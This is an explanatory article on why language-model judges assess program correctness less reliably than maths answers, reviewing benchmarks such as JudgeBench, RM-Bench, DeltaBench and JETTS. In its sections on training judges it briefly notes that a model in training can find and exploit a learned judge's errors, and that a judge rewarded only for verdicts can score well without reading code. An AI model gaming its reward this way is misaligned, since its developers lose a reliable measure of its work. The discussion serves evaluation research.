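# Why language-model judges struggle more with code correctness than with mathematical correctness

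## How a language model judges a program or a maths answer

Developers use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to check answers as well as to write them. One model writes a program or solves a maths problem, and a second model (or the same one, started afresh) reads the result and decides whether it is right. This is called "LLM-as-a-judge". Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used the term in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* for language models that grade chatbot replies in place of human raters. The model that produces the answer is the solver, its answer is the candidate, and the model that gives the verdict is the judge.

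Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a judge preferred the replies that people preferred. Correctness is a stricter standard. A program meant to sort a list either sorts it or does not, however pleasant its comments are to read. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue in *JudgeBench*, a test set for judges, that on hard problems the preferences of hired raters are a poor guide to which answer is right. Programs and maths problems suit the study of correctness because their answers can be checked without relying on opinion, by running the program or comparing the maths answer with a known one. In tests from 2024, judges still had more trouble with programs, and the explanations for this depend on details of how judging works.

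### What the judge receives and returns

Suppose the problem is to print the largest sum of any two numbers in a list. The judge receives the problem statement, a candidate (say, fifteen lines of Python) and an instruction to decide whether the program is correct. For a maths problem, such as how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 7, the candidate is usually half a page of working that ends in a value, here 128. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, a test set for judges of code, write the arrangement as

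J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q)

where p is the programming task, r the candidate or candidates, q the instruction and J the verdict. The sign ⊕ only means that the pieces go into the model as one text. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, a review of 42 studies, allow for one more input, a reference solution that does the task correctly, and for two more outputs, an explanation and advice on how to improve the candidate. With a reference solution at hand, much of the work becomes comparison. Judging without one is harder, and it is the usual situation when nobody has solved the problem yet.

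Under this formula, the judge reads the code as it would read an essay and, without running it, tries to work out what it would do. This is called execution-free judging, and it is what "judging" means in most studies of code judges. Some newer systems give the judge a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can run the program on inputs it chooses.

A language-model judge can assess candidates in pairs or one at a time. In pairwise judging, it compares two candidates for the same problem and picks the better one. In single-answer judging, it labels one candidate "correct" or "incorrect", or scores it on a scale such as one to five. Pairwise tests of correctness give the judge information that single-answer judging lacks, because exactly one of the two candidates is correct. The judge can look for the lines where two programs differ and decide which version is sound. However, as Zheng and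 colleagues point out, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so 10 candidates make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Single-answer scoring avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences between two candidates, and its scores tend to drift when the judge model changes.

Some judges give a score without an explanation. Developers train a reward model to give an answer a numerical score, which they use to train other models or to choose among answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, separates discriminative reward models, in which a layer that outputs a number replaces the layer that predicts the next word, from generative ones, which also write a critique. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) uses a method between the two. Its model reads the full record of an attempt to fix a software bug and outputs a single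 word, YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, with the rest going to other words, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A reward model of this kind scores one candidate at a time, but it can serve as a pairwise judge if it scores both candidates and the one with the higher score is chosen.

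Judges also differ in how much they write before they decide. Developers train a reasoning model to produce a long chain of thought before its answer, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and go back. Jiang and colleagues call these "thinking models". An ordinary model will also explain its steps if instructed to, but it usually writes far less and checks its work less.

### Why use a judge when a computer could run the program

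Running a program produces an output, but someone still has to know whether that output is right. For a new problem, there may be no record of the right output, which is one reason to judge the program by reading it.

A judge is most clearly needed when a solver produces many candidates. A model can write twenty programs for one problem in a few minutes, and the chance that at least one is correct is often much higher than the chance that the first one is. This helps little unless something can pick out the correct program, and He and colleagues describe judges in this role. Even where good tests exist, the solver may not be able to use them freely, because programming contests keep their tests secret and limit submissions. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a case study on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics with a limit of 50 submissions per problem.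 Contest systems usually return only a verdict or a score for each submission, without showing the input on which the program failed.

Developers also need an enormous number of scores for reinforcement learning, the stage of training at which a model produces answers and learns from a score on each. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends using a fixed rule wherever one is available, such as checking whether a maths answer matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests. A rule gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing, while a model in training can discover and exploit the errors of a learned judge. Shum and colleagues point out that tests return only pass or fail, so they cannot rank two failed attempts, and that the tests that come with real software projects are sometimes too narrow or unrelated to the bug in question.

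Developers mix the methods, sometimes in unexpected ways. According to the report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the model's developers scored code with rule-based checkers but used models to verify answers in science and mathematics. But tests are hard to construct for some programming tasks, such as web scraping and training AI models, according to He and colleagues. Tests also cannot measure whether code is readable.

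Running code to check it can also take a lot of setup, storage and time. A contest program needs little more than a Python interpreter or a C++ compiler, but code from a real software project needs the whole project around it, with the right version of every library it depends on. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that many projects will not build or run reliably even in a container, a packaged copy of a complete software environment. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the containers for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, take up 605 gigabytes, and those for the roughly 2,400 tasks in SWE-Gym take up about 6 terabytes. Preparing a container for one attempt took about 90 seconds in its experiments. The paper's own lighter method needs 89 gigabytes for the 500 tasks and about 23 seconds per attempt, so some of this storage and time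 is avoidable. The environments also need upkeep. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) ran a check over one such collection and marked 6.9% of the tasks invalid, most of them because the environment failed the test of its own starting state.

This last argument applies fully to large software projects but hardly at all to contest programs, which a laptop can run in seconds. Much of the research on code judges uses contest problems, where the main constraint is a shortage of trustworthy tests.

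### Where the true label comes from

Before anyone can grade a judge, each candidate needs a label, "correct" or "incorrect", from a source other than the judge.

For a program, that source is normally a test suite, a fixed set of inputs with a check on the output for each. *AutoCode* (2025) describes how programming contests use one. The system runs the program on every input and compares its output with the stored answer. The program counts as correct only if it passes every test within the time and memory limits. Otherwise the system reports a failure such as "wrong answer", "time limit exceeded" or "runtime error". Simple comparison doesn't work when a problem has several valid outputs, and Deng and colleagues had to write special checking programs for six of the 39 contest problems in their test set. Researchers who study judges use the same all-or-nothing rule, so in CodeJudgeBench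 a program that fails one test out of a hundred counts as incorrect, just as one that fails them all does.

An "unaccepted" label is more reliable than an "accepted" one, because failing a single sound test proves that a program is wrong, while passing every test shows only that it handled those inputs. Deng and colleagues therefore change a label from "accepted" to "unaccepted" when somebody finds a counterexample, meaning a legal input on which the program fails, that the official tests missed.

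Most maths problems in these studies are final-answer problems, whose solutions end in one short value. The label comes from comparing that value with an answer key. *Writing-Zero*, a paper of 2025, gives the rule in the form that training uses:

R = 1 if the given answer is equivalent to the key, and −1 otherwise.

The difficulty is in deciding whether two answers are equivalent. A program that compares text character by character will reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Tan and colleagues found that the automatic check had marked some correct answers wrong because of small formatting errors. They had a second language model extract and check each answer, and dropped every case where the model and the automatic check disagreed.

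An answer key covers only the final answer. If the working on the three-digit numbers contains two errors that cancel out and still arrives at 128, the label is "correct". A program has no final answer to check in this way, so its label depends on what the whole program does on every input in the test suite.

A proof has no final value to compare with an answer key, so either a mathematician reads it or its author writes it in a formal language that a proof checker can process step by step. Similar tools can check programs if someone has formally stated what the program must do. In the training system of *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the checker returns an overall success or failure, along with the location in the code and the reason for each claim it could not prove. Few of the programs that language models write come with a formal statement, so test suites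 remain the usual source of labels.

### What a guesser would score

An accuracy figure for a judge means little unless we know what a judge with no understanding would score. In pairwise judging, that baseline is 50% under some scoring methods but not others.

Zheng and colleagues observed that judges often favour whichever answer comes first, and they recommended showing each pair twice, with the order swapped. Researchers then score the results in one of two ways. Jiang and colleagues average the results of the two showings. Tan and colleagues give credit only if the two results together favour the correct candidate, so a judge that picks a different candidate when the order changes gets no credit.

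| A judge with no understanding that... | Average of the two orders | Correct choice needed in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| flips a coin at each showing | 50% | 25% |
| always picks the first candidate | 50% | 0% |
| always picks the longer candidate, when length has nothing to do with correctness | 50% | 50% |

A judge that guesses afresh each time would score 25% under this rule, because it has to guess correctly twice. The charts in JudgeBench mark random guessing at 50%, which is right for a judge with a steady but irrelevant preference. A score of 35% is therefore not necessarily worse than guessing.

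Allowing ties also changes the score a judge can get by guessing. JudgeBench counts a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win. A judge that chooses at random among "first", "second" and "tie" will pick the correct candidate in both orders one time in nine, and will pick it in one order and call a tie in the other two times in nine, for a score of 33%. This is the highest score random guessing can achieve if the judge is equally likely to choose "first" and "second".

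In single-answer judging, a judge's score can depend on the mix of correct and incorrect candidates. A coin flip still scores 50% on average, but a judge that always gives the same verdict scores the share of candidates that verdict fits. Deng and colleagues built a test set of 900 programs with two incorrect programs for every correct one, so a judge that always answers "incorrect" would score 67%. On a set that contains only faulty programs, it would score 100%.

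This is also a practical problem in training. Deng and colleagues trained their judge on a set of programs of which 85% were incorrect, so a judge rewarded only for its verdicts could score well without reading any code. They gave a correct "unaccepted" verdict only 0.05 of a possible 1.00 points and reserved most of the rest for a counterexample that actually made the program fail.

### Two ways to be wrong

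A judge of single answers can err in two directions.

| | Judge answers "correct" | Judge answers "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is correct** | right verdict | false rejection |
| **Candidate is incorrect** | false acceptance | right verdict |

Overall accuracy does not distinguish false acceptances from false rejections. Suppose two judges each assess the same 900 programs, 300 correct and 600 incorrect, and each gets 80% right, which leaves 180 mistakes. If the first judge's mistakes are all false acceptances, it has accepted 30% of the incorrect programs, while a second judge whose mistakes are all false rejections has rejected 60% of the correct ones.

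Whether a false acceptance or a false rejection does more harm depends on how the judge is used. When a solver keeps revising a program until the judge accepts it, a false acceptance stops the revisions while the program still has a bug. When the judge chooses among finished programs, a false rejection can discard the only correct one, as Deng and colleagues note.

Pairwise judging cannot distinguish accepting an incorrect program from rejecting a correct one. A judge that picks the wrong program out of two makes both errors at once, and the score doesn't show whether it missed a bug in the incorrect program or falsely detected one in the correct program.

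## The evidence that judges do worse on code than on maths

The claim that language models judge programs less well than maths answers rests mainly on JudgeBench, which Tan and colleagues built in 2024 and presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The comparison comes from a side experiment on whether checking a solution is easier than finding one, and Tan and colleagues discuss it in only a few sentences. Other researchers have scored the same judges on both subjects with different tasks, and their results only partly agree with JudgeBench. The judges in all these studies date from early 2025 or before, so the figures describe an earlier generation of models.

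### How JudgeBench builds its pairs

Tan and colleagues started with existing problems whose answers a computer can check. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, answer each problem several times, and dropped the problems it always got right or always got wrong. From each remaining problem they took one correct and one incorrect answer. They reasoned that a model that cannot answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

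Taking both answers from one model also removes some easy clues. Different models often write in different styles, and a judge might prefer the stronger model's style. In JudgeBench the correct answers average 562 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the incorrect ones 561, so a judge gains nothing by preferring the longer answer.

The finished set has 350 pairs, of which 154 test general knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 maths and 42 coding. The maths problems come from LiveBench, a regularly updated collection that draws on school competitions such as the American AMC 12. The coding problems come from LiveCodeBench, which collects contest problems from the sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. An appendix to the paper lists 46 maths pairs, but this must be an error, because GPT-4o's maths score of 75.00% is exactly 42 out of 56, and no whole number of correct answers out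 of 46 gives that percentage.

Tan and colleagues got a usable pair from more than half of the 100 maths problems they sampled, but only 42 pairs from the more than 300 problems in LiveCodeBench. Nobody matched the two sets of problems for difficulty. GPT-4o was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on most of the maths problems, but consistently right or consistently wrong on most of the coding problems.

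Judges see each pair of answers in both orders and must favour the correct one overall. To compare models, Tan and colleagues gave them all the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer before reading the candidates. This step helped GPT-4o in maths but not in coding.

### The same models as judges and as solvers

Judging would seem easier than solving, because the judge is shown a correct answer and only has to recognise it. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models solve the JudgeBench problems and comparing the results with the same models' scores as judges.

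| Model | Maths: solver | Maths: judge | Difference | Coding: solver | Coding: judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | +16.1 | 73.8% | 59.5% | −14.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | +5.4 | 88.1% | 64.3% | −23.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (corrected) | 67.9% | 69.6% | +1.8 | 66.7% | 50.0% | −16.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | +26.8 | 64.3% | 26.2% | −38.1 |

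All four models did better as judges than as solvers in maths, but worse in coding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 37 of the 42 coding problems but reliably picked the correct program in only 27 of the pairs.

The paper almost certainly swaps the reasoning and maths solver scores for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. It lists 67.86% in reasoning and 63.27% in maths, which would mean the model solved 66.5 of 98 reasoning problems and 35.4 of 56 maths problems. Swapping the scores gives whole numbers, 62 of 98 in reasoning and 38 of 56 in maths. With this correction, the model's judging score in maths exceeds its solving score by 1.8 points, or one problem, instead of 6.4 points.

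The overall scores hide the contrast between maths and coding, because the judges' gains over solvers in maths partly cancel out their losses in coding. Over all 350 problems, GPT-4o scored 54.6% as a solver and 56.6% as a judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% and 64.3%. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge follows its ability to solve quite closely. They suggest that maths and coding differ because programs are harder to evaluate, while logical errors in maths are usually easier to spot.

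Subtracting a solver's score from a judge's score mixes two kinds of measurement. A solver that guesses will almost never write a working program, but a judge that guesses will sometimes be right, which makes it more surprising that judges fell behind. However, the rule about order penalises judges that change their choice when the order changes. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, got credit on 11 of the 42 coding pairs. On the other 31, it may have chosen the wrong program both times or changed its choice. If it changed its choice on all 31, averaging the two orders would give it 63%, about the same as its score as a solver. Some of its deficit in coding could therefore come from inconsistent choices rather than a consistent preference for wrong programs.

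The solver scores also rule out the explanation that judges did worse on code because the coding problems were harder to solve. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each solved a clearly larger share of the coding problems than of the maths problems, and Llama 3.1 405B did about equally well on both.

### Results by type of judge

Tan and colleagues ran the Arena-Hard prompt on nine ordinary models and on several reasoning models, and they separately tested five reward models.

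| Judge | Type | Maths | Coding | Maths minus coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 75.0% | 59.5% | +15.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | ordinary | 69.6% | 45.2% | +24.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ordinary | 66.1% | 64.3% | +1.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | ordinary | 33.9% | 21.4% | +12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | ordinary | 69.6% | 50.0% | +19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ordinary | 60.7% | 52.4% | +8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ordinary | 44.6% | 33.3% | +11.3 |
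| Gemini 1.5 Pro | ordinary | 64.3% | 26.2% | +38.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | ordinary | 50.0% | 21.4% | +28.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | reward model | 83.9% | 50.0% | +33.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | 76.8% | 50.0% | +26.8 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | reward model | 66.1% | 50.0% | +16.1 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | reward model | 71.4% | 50.0% | +21.4 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | reward model | 64.3% | 54.8% | +9.5 |
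| o1-mini | reasoning | 82.1% | 78.6% | +3.6 |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 85.7% | 85.7% | 0.0 |
| o3-mini (low effort) | reasoning | 83.9% | 83.3% | +0.6 |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | reasoning | 85.7% | 92.9% | −7.1 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | reasoning | 87.5% | 100.0% | −12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 80.4% | 92.9% | −12.5 |

All nine ordinary models scored higher on maths than on code, by 18 points on average. The gap was very small for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 38 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

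The reward models give cleaner evidence because the order of the candidates cannot affect their scores. Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. Four of the five models got exactly 21 of the 42 coding pairs right, and the fifth got 23. In maths the same models scored between 64% and 84%. They could often tell a right maths answer from a wrong one but apparently had little or no ability to do the same for programs. Tan and colleagues note that developers probably trained these models on similar public collections of preferences, so the agreement between the five is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. A shortage of good programming examples in those collections could have affected all of them.

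Training a model specifically to judge did not reliably close the gap either. Tan and colleagues tested ten such judges, and eight scored higher in maths than in coding. The company Skywork made two of the ten from Llama models. Its smaller judge scored 73.2% in maths, 29 points above the Llama 3.1 8B model it started from, but its coding score was the same as that model's, 33.3%. Its larger judge scored 12.5 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B in maths but about 5 points lower in coding. The Skywork judges used their own instructions rather than the Arena-Hard prompt, so the training may not account for the whole difference.

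The scores of some other specialised judges are weak evidence of their ability to read code. PandaLM called a tie in 479 of 700 showings. It and the three JudgeLM judges could take in only 2,048 tokens, so Tan and colleagues cut off the beginning of long candidates. A maths answer cut this way still ends in its final value, but a program may not make sense without the missing lines.

The paper that is the main source for the gap between code and maths also shows that the gap disappears or reverses among its strongest judges, which are reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-preview judged the same share of pairs correctly in both subjects. Compared with GPT-4o, which missed 14 maths pairs and 17 coding pairs, it gained 6 pairs in maths and 11 in coding. Raising the reasoning effort of its successor, o3-mini, from low to high added 2 maths pairs and 7 coding pairs, which gave it a perfect score in coding.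 DeepSeek-R1 also did better in coding than in maths.

o3-mini may still misjudge some programs despite its perfect score on 42 pairs, because a judge with a true error rate of 7% would get all 42 right about one time in twenty. The problems are also all short contest tasks that GPT-4o sometimes solved.

### How much can 98 pairs show?

JudgeBench has 98 maths and coding pairs in all, which is few for a claim about two whole subjects. GPT-4o got 42 of 56 maths pairs and 25 of 42 coding pairs right. The standard error of the difference between two such shares is

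√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of pairs. With 0.75 of 56 and 0.595 of 42, this comes to 0.095, or 9.5 points. The 95% interval around GPT-4o's gap of 15.5 points therefore runs from about −3 to +34. If GPT-4o were in truth equally good at both subjects, a gap at least this large in one direction or the other would still turn up about one time in ten.

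For Gemini 1.5 Pro the interval runs from about 20 to 56 points, and for the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B from about 16 to 52, so chance is unlikely to explain either result. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it runs from −17 to +21, which is too wide to show whether the model does worse on code. There is also some evidence for the reversal in the best reasoning model, o3-mini with high effort, which made seven mistakes, all in maths. If the mistakes had fallen at random among the 98 pairs, the probability of all seven being in maths would be less than one in fifty. However, this was the most extreme of six results for reasoning models, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

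The nine ordinary models all judged the same 98 pairs, so their results are not nine separate confirmations. If the 42 coding pairs were unusually hard to tell apart, all nine models would have scored lower on code, and a study with other problems could find a much smaller gap. A study would need roughly 140 pairs in each subject to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as GPT-4o's.

Tan and colleagues checked whether their set was large enough by expanding the knowledge category from 154 pairs to 770. Six models kept the same ranking, although some scores moved by about 4 points. This suggests the ranking of judges is reliable, but it doesn't show whether 42 coding pairs are representative of coding tasks.

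Tan and colleagues also made a second set, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers. Claude's overall score as a judge dropped from 64.3% on the main set to 44.8% on this one, and GPT-4o's from 56.6% to 53.9%. A judge evidently has particular trouble with pairs it wrote itself, so GPT-4o is at a disadvantage on the main set, where it wrote the answers. Tan and colleagues give these results for all subjects together, and the second set's 34 maths and 31 coding pairs would have been too few to establish whether judges do worse on code.

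The evidence is somewhat stronger for the reversal between judging and solving than for the simple gap. GPT-4o scored 16.1 points higher as a judge than as a solver in maths but 14.3 points lower in coding, a swing of 30.4 points. If the judge and solver scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for this swing is about 4 to 57 points. The swing is 29 points (4 to 54) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65 points (38 to 91) for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 18 points (−9 to 45) for Llama 3.1 405B, the only one of the four models whose interval includes zero. The true intervals are probably narrower, because the models judged and solved the same problems, and a problem that is easy to solve is often easy to judge. So at least some leading models in 2024 were worse at judging, relative to solving, on these coding problems than on the maths problems.

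### A larger test of reward models

Large collections of code pairs, such as CodeJudgeBench, cannot measure the gap because they contain no maths. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested 36 reward models on 529 maths pairs and 228 code pairs. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer in each pair, as in JudgeBench. The maths problems come from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and the code problems come from HumanEvalPack, which sets the same 164 short tasks in six programming languages. The 228 code pairs therefore cover at most 164 different tasks.

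One code task is to round a number to the nearest whole number, with halves going away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15. The incorrect program uses Python's built-in `round`, which sends halves to the nearest even number and turns 14.5 into 14. The accompanying text wrongly states that `round` meets the requirement. To catch the mistake, a judge has to check a number ending in .5 and correctly predict what `round` returns.

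One of the maths problems asks for the values of x at which tan(arccos(x²)) is defined. The tangent is undefined at π/2, and arccos(0) equals π/2, so x cannot be 0. The incorrect answer states that arccos(0) is π/2 but then excludes x² = 1 instead of x = 0. The judge can find this contradiction in the text itself. These two examples show what a subtle error may look like in each subject, though they cannot prove a general difference.

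Liu and colleagues also tested how much presentation sways reward models. They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer so that it existed in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting. They compared every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one. The fairest comparison here is between answers in the same style. The 20 best reward models overall average 61.5% on these comparisons in maths and 54.7% in code, while guessing would give 50%. Eighteen of the 20 did better in maths.

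As in JudgeBench, the judges do worse on code than on maths, but the average gap is only about 7 points. The margin of error on a single model's gap is about 8 points either way, and many of the individual gaps are smaller than that. Three reward models appear in both studies, which allows a direct comparison.

| Reward model | JudgeBench: maths / coding | Gap | RM-Bench, same style: maths / code | Gap |
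|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8% / 50.0% | 26.8 | 65.9% / 56.9% | 9.0 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 66.1% / 50.0% | 16.1 | 68.2% / 56.6% | 11.6 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 71.4% / 50.0% | 21.4 | 71.6% / 50.0% | 21.6 |

All three models are better at maths than at code on both sets of problems, so the result on JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs was not entirely due to chance. But the Skywork model's gap between maths and code shrinks to a third when the problems change.

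Liu and colleagues describe maths and code together as the hardest areas for reward models, without singling out code. For many models, that is a better summary than saying code is harder. The weaker models score close to 50% in both subjects, and a judge that is guessing in both cannot show a difference between them. Over all combinations of style, 27 of the 36 models did better in maths than in code.

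Presentation can also hide the gap between maths and code. When the incorrect answer was the more elaborate of the two, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B mostly chose it in both subjects, and was correct only 28.4% of the time in maths and 30.7% in code. InternLM2-20B-Reward was correct 67.4% of the time in maths but only 37.1% in code.

This weakness has persisted beyond the models of 2024. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model that scored 70.6% on RM-Bench pairs whose answers were in the same style, but 42.4% when the incorrect answer was more elaborate. Weighting some training examples more heavily raised the second figure to 56.6%, but lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs where the correct answer was more elaborate. Their main results combine maths and code with chat and safety, so they do not show whether the gap between maths and code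 narrowed.

### Finding the faulty step

Judges did better on code than on maths in one test that asked them to find the errors in a piece of reasoning. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces this test, DeltaBench, which is built from the long chains of thought of reasoning models. It includes 562 chains on maths problems and 373 on programming problems. Chains across the whole test average about 4,400 tokens, and GPT-4 divided each chain into sections, 16 on average. Annotators with postgraduate degrees marked the sections that contain errors, and the judge had to list those sections.

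He and colleagues score the judges by a measure called F1, which combines two shares. Recall is the share of the faulty sections that the judge finds, and precision is the share of the sections it lists that are really faulty. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and He and colleagues calculate it for each chain and then take the average. Of the 17 language models that they tested as judges, 16 scored higher on programming than on maths. The exception, GPT-4o, scored 28.6 on maths and 28.5 on programming. The 17 models average 23 on maths and 30 on programming. The six reward models in the study, which score a chain step by step, split evenly, with three better on each subject.

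Eight of the language models also appear in JudgeBench.

| Model | JudgeBench: maths minus coding | DeltaBench: maths minus programming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +15.5 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | +24.4 | −4.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +38.1 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +8.3 | −10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +11.3 | −14.1 |
| o1-mini | +3.6 | −5.0 |
| o1-preview | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −12.5 | −5.1 |

The two columns use different units, so only their signs can be compared. Those signs show that these models are not generally unable to notice mistakes in programming work.

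DeltaBench does not refute JudgeBench, though, because the tasks have little in common. He and colleagues filtered the chains so that most would contain an error and asked the judge where the errors were, whereas a judge of finished programs has to decide whether there is an error at all. The chains also consist largely of reasoning in words about a program, which a judge can follow without working out what the program would do.

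The kinds of error also differ. In programming, 16.7% of the errors were mistakes of form and another 11.8% were specific to programming, such as faulty implementation. In maths, the most common errors were faulty reasoning, misunderstanding the problem and miscalculation. Some mistakes of form in code may be easy to see, which would help a judge on this test but not on JudgeBench, where the incorrect program often looks correct.

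F1 also depends on how common errors are. A judge that lists every section as faulty without reading any has 100% recall, and its precision equals the share of sections that are faulty. On a scale of 100, its F1 is 26 if that share is 15% and 40 if it is 25%. A modest difference in the share of faulty sections could therefore produce the whole 7-point advantage for programming. He et al. do not adjust their scores for this.

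Reasoning models had no advantage on DeltaBench. GPT-4o mini scored higher overall than o1-preview, although o1-preview was far ahead of it on JudgeBench in both code and maths. This also suggests that the two tests measure different abilities. On JudgeBench, a judge can choose the right one of two answers by solving the problem itself, but to list the faulty sections on DeltaBench, it has to follow someone else's reasoning from beginning to end.

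### Choosing the best of ten answers

In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark called JETTS to test how well judges pick one answer out of many. In the main task, a solver writes ten answers to a problem and the judge selects one. The study used ten judges, all models trained for judging, and up to eight solvers. The maths part has 2,913 problems in three sets, from school word problems to competition questions. The code part has 1,682 problems, also in three sets, with two-thirds of the problems from BigCodeBench.

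One of the ten answers is the solver's "greedy" answer, for which it takes the most probable next token at every step. The other nine involve some randomness and tend to be worse. Anyone without a judge would simply use the greedy answer, so Zhou and colleagues measure how far a judge improves on it:

h = (judge − greedy) / (oracle − greedy)

Here "judge" is the success rate of the answers the judge selects, "greedy" is the success rate of the greedy answers, and "oracle" is the success rate a perfect judge would reach. Suppose the greedy answer is right on 60% of problems and at least one of the ten answers is right on 80%. If the judge's selections are right on 64%, its h is 4/20, or 0.2. A judge whose selections are right less often than the greedy answers has a negative h.

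The best judge averaged 0.177 across maths, code and instruction following, which means it captured less than a fifth of the possible improvement. Four of the ten judges scored below zero, so taking the greedy answer would have worked better than using them.

Zhou and colleagues report that the larger judges helped most in maths and in following instructions, but no judge reliably improved on the solver's greedy answer in coding. This result agrees with JudgeBench's and rests on far more problems. In practice, a developer who generated ten programs and had a judge choose among them could not count on getting a better program than the greedy answer. The judges had between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and none was a reasoning model like those that erased the gap on JudgeBench.

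A judge with an h of zero has still done better than chance, so the coding result does not mean that the judges were guessing. Choosing at random among the ten answers gives an average h of −0.193 over all three parts, because the greedy answer is usually better than the rest. A judge with an h of zero rejects enough of the bad answers to match the greedy one, but not enough to gain anything from the other nine.

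## First explanation: a program must be right on every input

The simplest explanation for the weak results on code is that a judge of programs has more to establish. To accept 128 as the number of three-digit numbers divisible by 7 is to accept one equation. To accept a program is to accept a claim about every input that the problem statement allows. A program P is correct if

for every legal input x, P stops within the time and memory limits, and P(x) is a right output for x.

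A judge can justify rejecting program P with one counterexample, but to justify accepting it, the judge needs an argument that covers every input. Any fault may lie in a case that neither the problem statement nor the code mentions.

### A bug that one input in 1,024 exposes

Suppose the problem gives a list of whole numbers and asks for the largest sum of one or more neighbouring numbers. For the list 2, −5, 3, 1 the answer is 4, from the last two numbers. The candidate is this Python function:

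```python
def largest_sum(numbers):
    best = 0
    current = 0
    for x in numbers:
        current = max(x, current + x)
        best = max(best, current)
    return best
```

`current` is the largest sum of any run that ends at the number just read, and `best` is meant to be the largest sum found so far. The method is standard, and each line looks reasonable. The mistake is that `best` starts at 0, which may not be the sum of any run in the list.

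| List | Number read | `current` | `best` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −5, 3, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | −5 | −3 | 2 |
| | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| −3, −1, −4 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| | −4 | −4 | 0 |

The function returns 4 for the first list, which is right. For the second it returns 0, but the largest sum is −1, from the middle number alone. The function fails only when every number is negative, because if any number is zero or more, some run has a sum of at least 0 and the bad starting value doesn't affect the result. Starting `best` at the first number in the list would fix it.

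Random testing is a poor way to find this bug. If each of ten numbers is equally likely to be positive or negative, all ten are negative with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that n random lists include at least one such list is

1 − (1023/1024)ⁿ

which is about 2% for 20 tests and 62% for 1,000. It takes about 3,070 tests to reach 95%. With lists of 20 numbers, 1,000 tests would find the bug only about one time in a thousand.

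Someone who thinks of negative numbers can find the bug with a single test, such as the one-number list −1. A judge reading the code can also find it by tracing that list, which takes only one pass through the loop. If the judge never considers negative numbers, it can trace dozens of ordinary lists correctly and accept the program every time.

A program can also be incorrect because it is too slow. Another candidate might add up every possible run and keep the largest sum. It would return the right answer for every list, but a list of 100,000 numbers has about 5 billion runs, far too many for Python to handle in two seconds. To reject this candidate, the judge has to find the maximum list length in the problem statement and estimate how much work the program would do.

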